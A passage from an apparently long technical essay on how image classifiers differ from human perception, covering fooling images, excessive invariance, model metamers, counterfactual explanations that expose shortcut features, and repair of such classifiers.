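This method found a difference between people and classifiers even though, unlike the search for controversial stimuli, it doesn't look for a model's failures. People's boundary was between 0.47 and 0.49, depending on how strictly the generator followed the prompt. The boundaries of eight ordinary ImageNet classifiers were between 0.36 and 0.46, so they switched to "rabbit" while the blend contained more duck than it did when people switched. Most of them also switched more abruptly than people did. A network designed to resemble the brain's visual system was no closer to people than the others.

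The midpoint of 0.5 reflects only how the generator encodes the two words, so it isn't the correct answer. People and classifiers can still be compared with each other, but the comparison depends on the list of classes. Hu and colleagues counted three ImageNet classes as rabbits and two as ducks, "drake" and "red-breasted merganser". A picture of a duck unlike either would get a low duck score, which would push the classifier's boundary towards the duck end even if the classifier recognised ducks well. When they repeated the experiment with elephants and rabbits, people were again closer to the midpoint, but the classifiers' bias was smaller. Part of the original difference may therefore come from how ImageNet divides up ducks.

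## Does the model drop a label when people stop recognising the object?

A program that labels every picture "panda" hasn't learned what a panda is, but it would pass any robustness test because no alteration can change its label. Learning a concept includes learning where it stops applying, so we also need a reverse test, which changes a picture until people no longer see the original object and then checks whether the model drops its label too.

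Robust classifiers need this test in particular, because a network never practises dropping a label during adversarial training.

### Confident labels for meaningless patterns

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, looked for pictures that a network labels confidently, whether or not they resemble any photograph. They called the results fooling images. Their search imitated evolution:

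1. Start with random pictures, and store the highest-scoring one for each class.
2. Pick a stored picture and change it slightly at random.
3. Run the network on the result. If it scores higher for any class than the stored picture does, store it instead.
4. Repeat for thousands of rounds.

In one version, every pixel varied independently, and the pictures looked like television static. In the other, a small formula calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns. This second method had drawn recognisable objects on a website where people, instead of a network, chose which pictures to develop further. The drawing method therefore doesn't explain why the pictures selected using the network were meaningless.

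A digit classifier labelled some of these pictures with 99.99% confidence after fewer than 50 rounds of the search. AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the regular patterns with a median confidence of 88% across the 1,000 classes, about the same as for natural photographs. Its median confidence for static was 22%, but for 45 classes the search found static that it labelled with at least 99% confidence.

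Nguyen and colleagues judged the pictures themselves rather than testing other people. Zhou and Firestone showed people abstract patterns from this search and gave them 48 labels to choose from. People agreed with the network on only about a tenth of the patterns. Dujmović and colleagues broke these answers down by picture. A few patterns looked like their class, such as one of a chain-link fence. For 21 of the 48 patterns, people agreed with the network no more often than they would by guessing, and for 36 the most common human answer differed from the network's label.

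Many of the patterns repeat one feature, such as the buttons of a remote control. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They concluded that networks tend to learn an object's parts rather than its overall structure, because a network that had learned the structure should be less confident that a picture with endless buttons shows a remote control. At least in these pictures, extra parts counted as extra evidence, even in an arrangement that no real object has.

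### The same output for a different object

A fooling image has no original object that the model could fail to miss. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, instead replaced the object in a photograph while holding the network's output fixed. They built a network F that can also run backwards. It turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers, the first 1,000 of which are the class scores. The classifier ignores the rest. To make a test picture, they took the scores s from photograph A and the ignored numbers r from photograph B, and ran the network in reverse:

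x′ = F⁻¹(s_A, r_B)

The resulting pictures look like B, but the network gives them exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as it gives A. The network was about as accurate on ImageNet as some ordinary networks of the time. Jacobsen and colleagues also got closely matching scores from an ordinary network, ResNet-152, by adjusting the pixels step by step. They judged the pictures by eye and reported no human study.

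They call this failure excessive invariance, where the network ignores changes that matter for the class. Some invariance is unavoidable. In the linear example, one score summarises 50,176 pixels, so a picture can change in 50,175 independent directions without affecting the score. Suppose a photograph of a gibbon scores +1.5. Changing every pixel by about one and a half file steps can lower its score to −1.5, the same as the original panda photograph's, even though people still see a gibbon.

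This picture, which shows a gibbon but is labelled "panda", is an adversarial example when compared with the gibbon photograph, and a case of the object changing while the label stays the same when compared with the panda photograph. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that if the change can be of any size, the two failures always consist of the same pictures with different starting points. The reverse test therefore adds little unless it limits the size of the change or requires more than a matching label. Tramèr and colleagues note that the test is otherwise trivial. Given a handwritten 8, a tester could present any other digit that the model happens to mislabel "8".

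Jacobsen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the usual training loss, which can be low as long as the scores predict the label, even if they don't use every relevant feature. To test this, they added a single pixel to each training digit, whose position gave away the class. Their network learned to label these digits almost perfectly, but without the pixel it got 57% of digits wrong. They then changed the training to keep label information out of the ignored numbers. The error rate without the pixel fell to 35%, and swapping the ignored numbers now changed only a digit's style.

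### Matching the activity inside the network

Vision scientists use the word metamers for stimuli that are physically different but look identical to people, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same colour. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They started with random noise and adjusted its pixels to make this quantity as small as possible:

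‖a(x′) − a(x)‖ / ‖a(x)‖

Here a(x) is the list of activations that a photograph x produces at a chosen layer. Each layer depends only on earlier ones, so images whose activations closely match at one layer also get matching labels. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than two random pictures' activations match each other, and the network gave it the same label as the photograph.

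About 20 people in each experiment saw photographs and metamers, each followed by a burst of noise, and chose among 16 icons of familiar objects. Metamers from early layers were easy to recognise because they nearly reproduced the photograph. Recognition fell from layer to layer, and for the last layers of all ten standard networks it was close to the 6% expected from guessing. The answers to these late metamers had no reliable pattern, so people probably saw noise rather than some other object.

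This is stronger evidence than the fooling images provide. If two pictures produce the same activity at a layer, no later layer can distinguish them, so the network has discarded whatever people use to recognise the object. However, the search doesn't sample all matching pictures evenly, so the results don't show what share of them people would fail to recognise. When Feather and colleagues biased the search toward smooth pictures, people recognised the pictures more often. They left this bias out of their main tests because, like a generative prior, it can make a network look more human than it is.

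Training networks without labels, or on pictures that discourage reliance on texture, didn't solve the problem. Adversarial training made the metamers clearly more recognisable, though still less so than photographs. Training with random noise of the same strength didn't have this effect. But among robust classifiers, the more robust ones didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers. For example, two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet people recognised the metamers of one much better. A classifier's ability to resist small changes therefore seems partly separate from its ability to notice large changes that matter to people.

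Other networks also failed to recognise most of the late metamers, and they tended to fail on the same ones as people. Much of what a network ignores must therefore be specific to that network. People might have individual blind spots of this kind too, but nobody can check, because making a person's metamers would require detailed access to their brain activity. Feather and colleagues reply that recognition doesn't require these blind spots, because changes to a network's training can reduce them. People could still have them even if they are avoidable.

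In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the peculiarities by making each metamer match several networks at once. Other networks then recognised about 42% of the late-layer metamers, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. These scores measure recognition by networks, which can differ from recognition by people. For example, robust self-attention networks produced natural-looking metamers that other networks recognised poorly.

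### A 3 that turns into an 8

Training a model to keep its label when an image changes can make it more likely to keep that label even when people no longer recognise the object. For example, closing the two gaps on the left side of a handwritten 3 makes it an 8. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), if this turns 24 black pixels white, the Euclidean distance from the original is √24, or about 4.9.

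We can lower the contrast of the same 3 by darkening the white pixels by 0.2 and lightening the black ones by 0.2. All 784 pixels change, so the distance is 0.2 × √784 = 5.6, but people still see a 3.

A model that keeps its label for every change up to 5.6 has to label the 8 as a "3". If we lower the limit to 4.8 to exclude the 8, training no longer covers the faded 3, and the model may mislabel it. No single limit works for both pictures, because by this measure the 8 is closer to the original than the faded 3 is. Tramèr and colleagues show that the same conflict arises with any distance measure that sometimes places a picture of another class closer than one of the same class.

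The test used 100 real digits. For each one, a program found a similar digit from another class, shifted or rotated it slightly, and copied parts of it into the original. When the program changed as few pixels as possible, 55 of the digits looked like a different digit to most of the 40 human raters. In a second version, no pixel could change by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This still lets an editor fade a white stroke to 0.6 and raise the black around it to 0.4, so that the stroke almost disappears. Under this limit, the program changed the human label of 37% of the digits, and a researcher editing by hand changed 88%.

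Another team had proved that its classifier keeps the correct original label on at least 87% of test digits under any change within this limit. The classifier agreed with people on 63% of the program's pictures and only 12% of the hand-edited ones, the same scores that a classifier that never changed its label would have got. The proof is correct, but when a permitted change makes people see a 3 as an 8, a classifier that is guaranteed to keep its label will still wrongly answer 3.

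Ordinary classifiers also made many of these mistakes. With a limit of 0.3 per pixel, an ordinary classifier agreed with people on 33% of the digits whose human label had changed, and one trained to resist such changes agreed on none. Only a few dozen human labels changed under this limit, so the percentages are rough, but the same trend appeared in models trained with a range of limits, including some below 0.1. Jacobsen (2019) had already reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that robust classifiers were more vulnerable in this way than ordinary ones.

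MNIST contains few borderline digits, so excessive invariance doesn't lower test accuracy. For example, a model can score well by relying on the number of bright pixels, which predicts the class 8 fairly well and hardly changes under small alterations, although people don't recognise an 8 this way. Shifting and rotating the digits during training made models agree with people more often, but those trained with large limits still did worse than an ordinary classifier.

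This finding seems to conflict with the metamer results, in which adversarial training made networks more human-like, but the experiments measure different things. Tramèr and colleagues examined the final labels networks gave to images within a limited distance of a digit, and the limit was often generous. Metamers instead match a photograph's internal activity in the network, and can differ from the photograph itself by any amount. A network could preserve more visible detail internally and still call an altered 3 a 3 after people no longer see one. The trade-off may matter less for photographs, where the limits are usually much tighter. But it isn't confined to digits, since observers have taken an altered house for a road within a common limit for photographs.

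### Large changes with the same label

Borji proposed in 2022 to reverse the usual constraint. Instead of a small change that flips the label, the search looks for a large change that doesn't:

D(x, x′) > ε and f(x′) = f(x)

D is the distance between the two pictures, and ε is now the smallest change allowed. In his experiments of July 2026, Borji changed the pixel values step by step to raise the probability of the original label. Whenever the picture came closer than ε to the original, the program moved it back out to that distance.

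An image that meets these two conditions reveals a mistake only if people no longer recognise the object. Two different photographs of a dog are also far apart, and a good classifier should label both "dog". When Borji ran the search on handwritten digits, a second network still classified 94% of them correctly after the largest change, so most were probably still legible to people.

Borji tested this in a pilot on CIFAR-10 photographs, giving five people a "cannot tell" button. As a control, the participants also saw photographs with random noise of the same Euclidean size. The model kept the original label on every picture from the search.

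| Size of change | People correct, search | People pressing "cannot tell", search | People correct, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 85% | 7% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 0% | 81% |
| 5 | 63% | 11% | 50% |
| 8 | 37% | 37% | 44% |
| 12 | 9% | 78% | 8% |
| 16 | 8% | 83% | 5% |

Each percentage for the altered pictures from the search is based on only 12 to 23 answers, which is too few for the differences between the search and random noise to be reliable. The 8% in the last row is one correct answer out of 12.

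Borji also used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, as a substitute for people. At the largest changes, CLIP correctly classified 24% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 33% of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, compared with 10% for guessing. The noise control gave opposite results on the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, at size 8, CLIP recognised 66% of the pictures changed by the search but only 17% of those with equal noise. On the ImageNet photographs, at the largest size, it recognised 33% of those changed by the search and 61% of those with noise. We therefore can't conclude that the search generally preserves visible content, or that it generally destroys more than noise does.

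CLIP is also a doubtful substitute for people in this test. At size 8 it recognised 66% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, while the five people recognised 37%. Part of the gap may arise because people could press "cannot tell", while CLIP had to choose a class every time. Guessing alone can't explain a difference this large, but the size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 19 human answers.

I think the control helps most in explaining why people failed. At the two largest sizes, people did about equally badly with random noise, so the search needn't have done anything special to stop them seeing the object. The control doesn't explain how the model kept its label. Random noise of the largest size cut a second network's accuracy on these photographs to about 15%, so classifiers don't simply ignore changes this large. The search probably hid the object and added other patterns that the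 model treats as evidence for the class. If so, the experiment has more in common with fooling images than with a model that fails to notice a missing object. Someone could test for that failure by erasing the object from a photograph, without using the model to guide the changes, and then checking the model's label.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar search in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) and concluded that such pictures occur throughout the space of possible images, not only near photographs. For complex photographs, another network rarely gives these pictures the same label. In Borji's experiments, a second ImageNet network gave the original label to about 10% of them at a moderate size and to almost none at the largest. Like metamers, they mostly show which images one particular network assigns to a label.

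### Why confidence and robust training didn't help

The model was nearly 100% confident about pictures in which people saw only coloured noise. A classifier usually turns its scores s into probabilities with this formula:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If the score is 8 for "dog" and 0 for each of nine other classes, the probability of "dog" is 2,981 / 2,990, or 99.7%, whether the picture shows a dog or noise. The formula compares the classes with one another and doesn't measure whether the picture looks like any of them. The search also works by raising this probability, so high confidence was guaranteed once it succeeded.

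Borji tried two detectors based on the model's output, and neither flagged any of the CIFAR-10 pictures. He also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and found it almost perfect. But that measure counts the original label as correct even when nobody can see the object. If we compare confidence with people's answers, the gap is about 92 percentage points at the largest change. Detectors based on a network's internal features can do better, but a search can be designed to evade them.

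Adversarial training didn't stop the search from succeeding either. A model trained to resist small changes still kept its label on every picture at the largest size. This isn't surprising, because its training used only pictures close to photographs and rewarded it for keeping their labels. However, Borji didn't show people the pictures made for this model, so the result doesn't show that they would disagree with the label as often. Robust classifiers have gradients with visible features, and their metamers are easier to recognise, so the search may have left more of the object visible or even redrawn it.

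### When no label on the list is right

An ordinary classifier must choose one of its labels even for pure noise, and it isn't obvious that this counts as an error. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires an adversarial example to belong to a real class, and Tramèr and colleagues likewise limit their invariance examples to pictures that people can label. Neither definition covers Borji's noisiest pictures or the fooling images that nobody recognises.

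The model's choice of label in these cases need not count against it, because a person who had to pick one of ten classes would also pick something, as people did with the abstract patterns. Its high confidence is harder to justify. If a picture contains no information about its class, a classifier should give each class a probability equal to its frequency, which is 10% for every class in CIFAR-10, so 99% confidence in any label is a mistake.

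Labelling an 8 as "3" is a clearer error than labelling noise as an object, because the correct label was one of the model's options. The altered digits are therefore better evidence that a model's categories differ from human ones. The noise images mainly show that the model can't reject a picture, which nobody trained it to do.

An obvious remedy is to add a "none of these" class. Nguyen and colleagues retrained their networks with fooling images as an extra class, then searched for new ones. This failed on handwritten digits. After 15 rounds of retraining, the search still found new patterns that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. It worked much better on ImageNet, where the network's median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88% to 12%.

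But when Nguyen and colleagues showed the ImageNet network 70 recognisable pictures from the website where people had guided the drawing program, it put 45 of them in the new class. It had apparently learned what the program's pictures look like, rather than to reject whatever people can't recognise. A fair test would offer both people and the model a "none of these" answer, and count the recognisable pictures that the model rejects as well as the meaningless ones it accepts. Otherwise a model could do well by rejecting everything unusual.

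Nguyen and colleagues suggested another remedy, a model that also estimates how probable a picture is and lowers its confidence when the picture is very unlikely. They couldn't test this on ImageNet because the generative models of 2014 weren't good enough. Models that learn what whole images look like have since done well on controversial stimuli, but those tests don't measure how often such a model rejects the pictures that people reject.

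CLIP can compare an image with any caption instead of a fixed list of labels, but a high score still doesn't guarantee that the image shows what the caption describes. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, 2023) presents single images that CLIP matches strongly with many very different captions, although people see either nothing recognisable in them or something unrelated to the captions.

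## Can counterfactual images expose reliance on the wrong feature?

A counterfactual image can differ visibly from the original and still show the same kind of object. Suppose a classifier was trained to tell smiling faces from serious ones on photographs with a copyright tag in the corner, and the tag was usually bolder on the smiling faces. A search for an image that the classifier labels "not smiling" might fade the tag and leave the mouth unchanged. People would still call the face smiling, so the altered photograph is an adversarial example, like the altered panda. But people can also see that the tag faded, which suggests that the tag is a shortcut feature.

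A label flip is easier to investigate when the change to the image is visible. Someone who suspects that the classifier relies on the tag can fade it in a hundred other photographs and count how often the label changes. This reliance is also more likely to cause mistakes in ordinary use than sensitivity to invisible changes, because many people smile in photographs that have no tag. Researchers call a classifier with such a fault a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

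A tag that fades in one image doesn't prove that the classifier relies on tags. The change may have come from the image generator alone, or the search may have found a feature that the classifier hardly uses. Researchers can check this most easily in classifiers with faults they planted themselves.

### Classifiers with planted faults

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, used three collections in which they knew the shortcut:

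- **Tagged faces.** These are photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with an added copyright tag that predicts whether the person is smiling.
- **Coloured squares.** Each image shows a small square on a plain background. The correct label depends on the brightness of the square, but the brightness of the background usually matches it and covers far more pixels.
- **Tumour slides.** These are microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue from the Camelyon17 collection. The healthy samples come from one hospital and the cancerous ones from another, so a classifier can succeed by recognising the hospital.

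An ordinary accuracy test can miss these faults. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), Delzer and Bender trained a classifier on tumour slides where the hospital matched the diagnosis 98% of the time. It labelled 99.0% of the validation images correctly, because the hospital matched the diagnosis in those images too. On a test set with equal numbers of healthy and cancerous samples from each hospital, it labelled only 55.3% correctly, and its accuracy fell to 9.2% for the worst combination of hospital and diagnosis.

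### How the smooth search works

Bender and colleagues argue that earlier methods focus on realistic images and small changes, and neglect whether the change reflects what the classifier mainly responds to. Their method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), combines a diffusion model with three other mechanisms.

The first is smoothing. Suppose the score for "smiling" falls from +5 to −5 as the tag fades, but with many small dips. A search that follows the slope can get stuck in a dip before the label changes. It can also find a narrow dip below zero close to the original photograph, which flips the label but doesn't reflect the general trend. To avoid this, the researchers train a copy of the classifier to reproduce its outputs on blended and adversarially altered images. The copy's score changes more gradually, so the search follows the copy's gradient.

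The second mechanism restricts the change to a few regions. The program penalises the total change in pixel values and repeatedly restores parts of the image to their original pixels. The third mechanism forces later images to differ from earlier ones. If the first counterfactual removes a man's bow tie, the program blocks that change, so the next one might have to remove his hat instead.

For each counterfactual, the program works as follows:

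1. Add noise to the current image and let the diffusion model clean it.
2. Change the image in the direction that lowers the copy's score for the original class.
3. Block changes that repeat an earlier counterfactual.
4. Restore the original pixels outside a few regions.
5. Repeat until the original classifier changes its label.

As in cone projection, the gradient comes from a second network that is probably more robust than the classifier under test. In cone projection that network learned from correct labels, but here it is a copy that learns from the tested classifier's outputs. If the classifier relies on the tag, the copy should too, which makes it a better guide to the classifier's faults. The copy could still exaggerate visible features that the classifier uses only a little.

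### Does a copy of the classifier flip too?

To find out whether a flip depends on quirks of one network's weights, Bender and colleagues train another copy from a different random start and show it the images that flipped the original. The non-adversarial rate is

NA = (images that flip both the original and the copy) / (images that flip the original)

If 100 of 200 altered images flip the original and 60 of those also flip the copy, NA is 60%.

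The name is misleading because an image can count as "non-adversarial" even when its human label hasn't changed. If a classifier relies on the tag, a copy of it probably will too. Fading the tag then flips both networks' labels, and NA can reach 100% without any mouth moving. NA measures how stable a flip is, and a stable flip may come from the mouth, the tag or a faint pattern that both networks respond to.

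Later work by the same group makes this limitation clearer. In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) use a related measure, the share of all attempts that flip both networks. They call the second network a ground-truth oracle, but explain that it is only another classifier trained to copy the original. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) concede that their measures of image quality "cannot tell a semantic edit from a transferable adversarial one". They suspect that SCE gets some of its high scores on faces by painting masks and textures that flip several networks at once.

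### Does retraining on the images help?

The second main measure comes from a repair procedure introduced in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023). A judge looks at each counterfactual image and decides whether its true class has changed. If the smile has gone, it is a true counterfactual. If only the tag has faded, it is a false counterfactual and goes into the training data with its original label, "smiling". After retraining on many smiling faces with faint tags, the classifier has less reason to rely on the tag. (The original procedure also added the true counterfactuals under their new labels, but later versions discard them.)

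Bender and colleagues then test the classifier on images without the planted correlation and calculate

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (error rate before)

Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The error rate was 40%, so the gain is 20/40, or 50%. A rise from 90% to 95% is also a gain of 50%, and a fall from 60% to 56% is a gain of −10%.

The table gives the results for tagged faces and a ResNet-18 classifier. ACE, DiME and FastDiME are earlier diffusion methods that follow the tested classifier's gradient. The third column of numbers is the product of the first two.

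| Method | Flips the original | Non-adversarial rate | Flips both, out of all attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19.0% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11.0% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.5% | 8.25% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 94.0% | 69.6% |

SCE did best on both main measures. DiME flipped the original almost as often, but few of its flips carried over to the copy, and retraining on its images hardly helped. When the researchers replaced ResNet-18 with a self-attention network, SCE still led, but its gain was only 30.9%, compared with 16.0% for ACE.

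A high non-adversarial rate doesn't guarantee a high gain. On the tumour slides, SCE's rate was 100% but its gain was 22.0%. On the coloured squares, ACE's rate was 100%, but it flipped only 3.4% of the images and its gain was zero.

The squares also show how a counterfactual can mislead. The researchers knew that the classifier depended mainly on the background, so they could compare how often the images changed the background with how often the background dominated the decision. A score of 100% means the two rates match. SCE scored 103.9%, ACE 36.7%, FastDiME 7.4% and DiME 0%. The earlier methods tended to change the small square instead, so someone looking at their images could have concluded that the classifier was using the right feature.

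Bender and colleagues removed SCE's mechanisms one at a time on this collection. Without smoothing, only 2% of the images flipped and the gain fell from 93.4% to zero. The gain fell to 32.8% without the diffusion model and to 68.7% without the restriction to a few regions. Removing locking lowered it only to 89.9%, probably because these images contain only one important shortcut.

### How stable are the gains?

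The same group repeated the test on squares in later papers. The October 2025 figures below come from accuracies reported in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 figures come from the two papers that introduced a newer method, DiDAE.

| Method | June 2025 | October 2025 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
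|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.8% |
| DiME | 9.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% |
| FastDiME | −3.3% | 75.7% | 8.8% | 66.3% |
| SCE | 93.4% | 88.8% | 88.8% | 90.6% |

SCE's result is stable and always the best of the four. The others vary so much that a low gain may depend more on an experiment's settings than on the method. This may also apply to the tagged faces, where ACE's large disadvantage from June had disappeared in the October 2025 experiments. In those, retraining raised accuracy from 51.4% to 79.4% with ACE and to 79.6% with SCE.

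Bender, Kunz and colleagues consider gain the most trustworthy measure, since the final accuracy comes from real images. They argue that a meaningless pattern can't produce a gain because it teaches the classifier nothing. I think this is too strong. Adding faintly altered images under their original labels is a form of adversarial training, which can itself change the features a network relies on. A gain shows that the images were useful for training, but not that a person could have seen the fault in them.

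### A judge who already knows the answer

In most of these experiments the judge is an oracle classifier trained on data without the planted correlation. It already separates smiles from tags, so the experiments don't test whether a judge could discover that the tag matters. The gain therefore measures what a nearly ideal judge could achieve with the images. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues defend this design because it is reproducible and doesn't favour explanations that match what users expect. Those are reasonable grounds for using gain to compare methods, but they don't establish whether people would find the fault.

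Some of the evidence comes from human judges. Bender, Delzer and colleagues had a person judge the images of squares, with a weaker planted correlation. Retraining on those judgements improved the classifier, though less than retraining on the oracle's. Retraining on random judgements reduced the classifier to guessing. Bender, Kunz and colleagues made the task quicker by grouping images that contained the same kind of change and labelling each group once. On squares the gain was 80.1%, compared with 79.2% for the oracle. On photographs of blond and non-blond people the gain was 20.9%, compared with 32.7% for the oracle. But the researchers did the labelling themselves and knew which fault they had planted.

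A test with outside users gave less encouraging results. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people to work out which attributes of artificial images a classifier relied on. Counterfactual images helped them about as much as seeing various inputs with the classifier's predictions. The counterfactuals came from an older type of generator, so images from newer generators might help more. Still, the result shows why a simulated judge can't replace a test with users.

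### Faults that nobody planted

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues also applied SCE to classifiers trained on CelebA without a planted fault. To change the label from "blond" to "not blond", SCE sometimes darkened the hair and sometimes changed features linked to gender, for example by adding a beard. The researchers take these images as evidence that the classifier uses gender as a shortcut. For a smile classifier, SCE either covered the smile with heavy make-up or drew a black outline around the face without changing the mouth.

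This is plausible, because few of the blond people in CelebA are men. But the diffusion model learned from the same kind of photographs and could have picked up the same association. It might then produce counterfactuals with beards even for a classifier that looked only at hair.

*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) helps separate these explanations by comparing two smile classifiers, one trained on faces where the men smiled and the women didn't, and one trained without this bias. When the method changed the smile in an image, it also changed the person's apparent gender for the biased classifier but not for the other. Since the method was the same, this suggests that the classifier caused the difference. A similar comparison for "blond" would need a second classifier trained on equal numbers of blond men and women.

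Such controls matter because explanations can also raise false alarms. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (Tong and Kagal, 2020) studied explanations that highlight the features behind a decision. Explanations of biased classifiers tended to suggest bias, but so did explanations of relatively unbiased ones, which made the degree of bias hard to estimate.

More recently, Bender, Kunz and colleagues found a possible shortcut in an ImageNet classifier trained on ordinary photographs to tell freight cars from passenger cars. They used DiDAE, which changes one direction at a time in a pretrained network's internal description of a picture, then generates the altered version. They counted a flip only if the real classifier changed its label and a new measurement showed that the picture had changed along the intended direction. Changes to the car's body produced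 the most flips, followed by rail tracks and graffiti. Another team had already reported graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars, but the rail tracks were a new finding.

To test the method, the researchers also planted a fault in a classifier that separated fireboats from lifeboats. The planted feature, a jet of water, ranked first, with 92 confirmed flips. The confirmation step changed the ranking considerably. One direction seemed to cause 309 flips judging by the internal numbers alone, but only four occurred in the generated pictures.

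The rail tracks probably have only a weak influence on how the classifier labels ordinary photographs. It mislabelled one of 17 passenger cars with tracks and one of 28 freight cars with tracks. If tracks alone were enough to produce the label "freight car", it would have got many more of those passenger cars wrong. The edited pictures often replaced the whole scene with a view down an empty track, so they didn't separate the effect of the tracks from the effect of removing the car. They show that the classifier will label an empty track a freight car, which is a fault, but they provide little evidence about how it distinguishes actual passenger cars from freight cars.

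### Changing a chosen concept directly

A researcher who already suspects that a classifier relies on a particular feature can change that feature directly instead of searching for a change that flips the label. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) chose a concept such as grass and used a separate network to find it in existing photographs. They changed its appearance with style transfer, which gives one part of a picture the texture of another image. Grass might become snow, for example, while the rest of the photograph keeps its content. They then measured how much the classifier's accuracy fell for each class.

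Altering the grass in images reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy on "croquet ball" by 25% but didn't change its accuracy on "collie". Its accuracy on other classes also depended on objects that often appear with them. Altering dresses hurt recognition of "groom", altering people hurt "tench" (a fish that anglers often hold up in photographs), and altering roads hurt "race car".

The tested classifier plays no part in making these pictures, so they can't contain a faint pattern computed to fool it. The collies serve as a control, because accuracy on them should also have fallen if the altered grass had made every photograph too strange to classify.

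How much accuracy drops still depends on the replacement. Making plants look floral reduced accuracy on "damselfly" 15% more than making them look snowy, so part of the effect may come from what the edit adds rather than what it removes. The method also requires that someone think of the right concept and that a network be able to find it. For example, a list of common objects wouldn't include the tint of one hospital's slides.

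A drop also doesn't prove that the classifier differs from people. A croquet ball is small and plain, so people may also recognise it partly from the lawn. A wedding dress could help them identify the man beside it as a groom. To find out, someone would have to show people the same edited photographs and compare their errors with the classifier's.

### Repairing the classifier

Santurkar and colleagues also used concept edits to change the classifier. They adjusted one layer so that the network's response to a snowy road matched its response to an ordinary road. Doing this with a single edited photograph of a police van reduced errors on other vehicles in snow. The adjustment added only three errors on 246 ImageNet test images that contained snow. They used the same technique on a version of CLIP that labelled household objects "iPod" when someone attached a piece of paper with that word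 on it. One edited example corrected all the errors in their test.

This works when the designer already knows the fault, whereas retraining on false counterfactuals needs only a judge who can recognise the correct class. Bender, Delzer and colleagues tried this retraining on images of rat ovaries, which contain a naturally occurring shortcut. The classifier had to distinguish primordial follicles from growing ones, which have additional cells or cell layers. Growing follicles are usually larger, so a rule based on size alone would get 82% of the 1,507 images right. A counterfactual made before retraining changed the follicle's size, while one made afterwards changed the cells that define the class.

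Delzer and Bender compared this procedure with four others. One retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each combination of class and shortcut, and another gives more weight to the combination with the most errors. The other two remove or penalise the network's response to the shortcut. All four require labels showing which images contain the shortcut, and the researchers supplied correct ones. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut, with each counted equally, for the follicles and for the collections where both classes had a 98% match with the shortcut.

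| Collection | Before repair | Best of the four other methods | Retraining on counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured squares | 51.1% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Tagged faces | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair and gender | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour slides | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 83.9% |

Retraining on counterfactuals came first in six of the nine settings tested. It failed in a version of the tumour task where only one diagnosis was strongly linked to a hospital. Average accuracy stayed at 75.4%, but accuracy on the worst combination of diagnosis and hospital fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

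The comparison isn't entirely fair. The other methods received labels for the shortcut, but the counterfactual method received an oracle classifier trained on data without the planted correlation. Bender also helped develop the winning method. On the follicles, the test set had only about 150 images, a tenth of the collection, so a lead of 1.2 points means very little.

Extra images alone don't explain the improvement. Bender, Delzer and colleagues also used a diffusion model to vary the training images without targeting the classifier's faults. This raised accuracy on the tagged faces to 63.1% and on the squares to 54.9%, but made no difference on the other three collections.

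Even the successful repairs were incomplete. After retraining, the smile classifier still mislabelled about a fifth of the balanced test images, and it was right only 51.2% of the time on its worst combination of smile and tag.

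## Can a human concept be found inside the network?

Most tests of a classifier alter a picture and record the label. A flipped label doesn't show whether the network failed to detect the object or detected it but gave other cues more weight. To distinguish these cases, researchers study the network's activations, the numbers its units pass on as they process a picture.

Freiesleben proposes two criteria for saying that part of a network represents a human concept. The part can be a single unit, a group of units or a direction in the space of activations. It must respond to instances of the concept, which he calls coactivation. It must also have the concept's functional role, so that removing or changing the part removes or changes the concept's effect on the prediction. Suppose a unit becomes active whenever a picture contains snow. If switching it off doesn't change how the network labels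 ski slopes, the unit meets the first criterion but not the second.

### From example pictures to a concept vector

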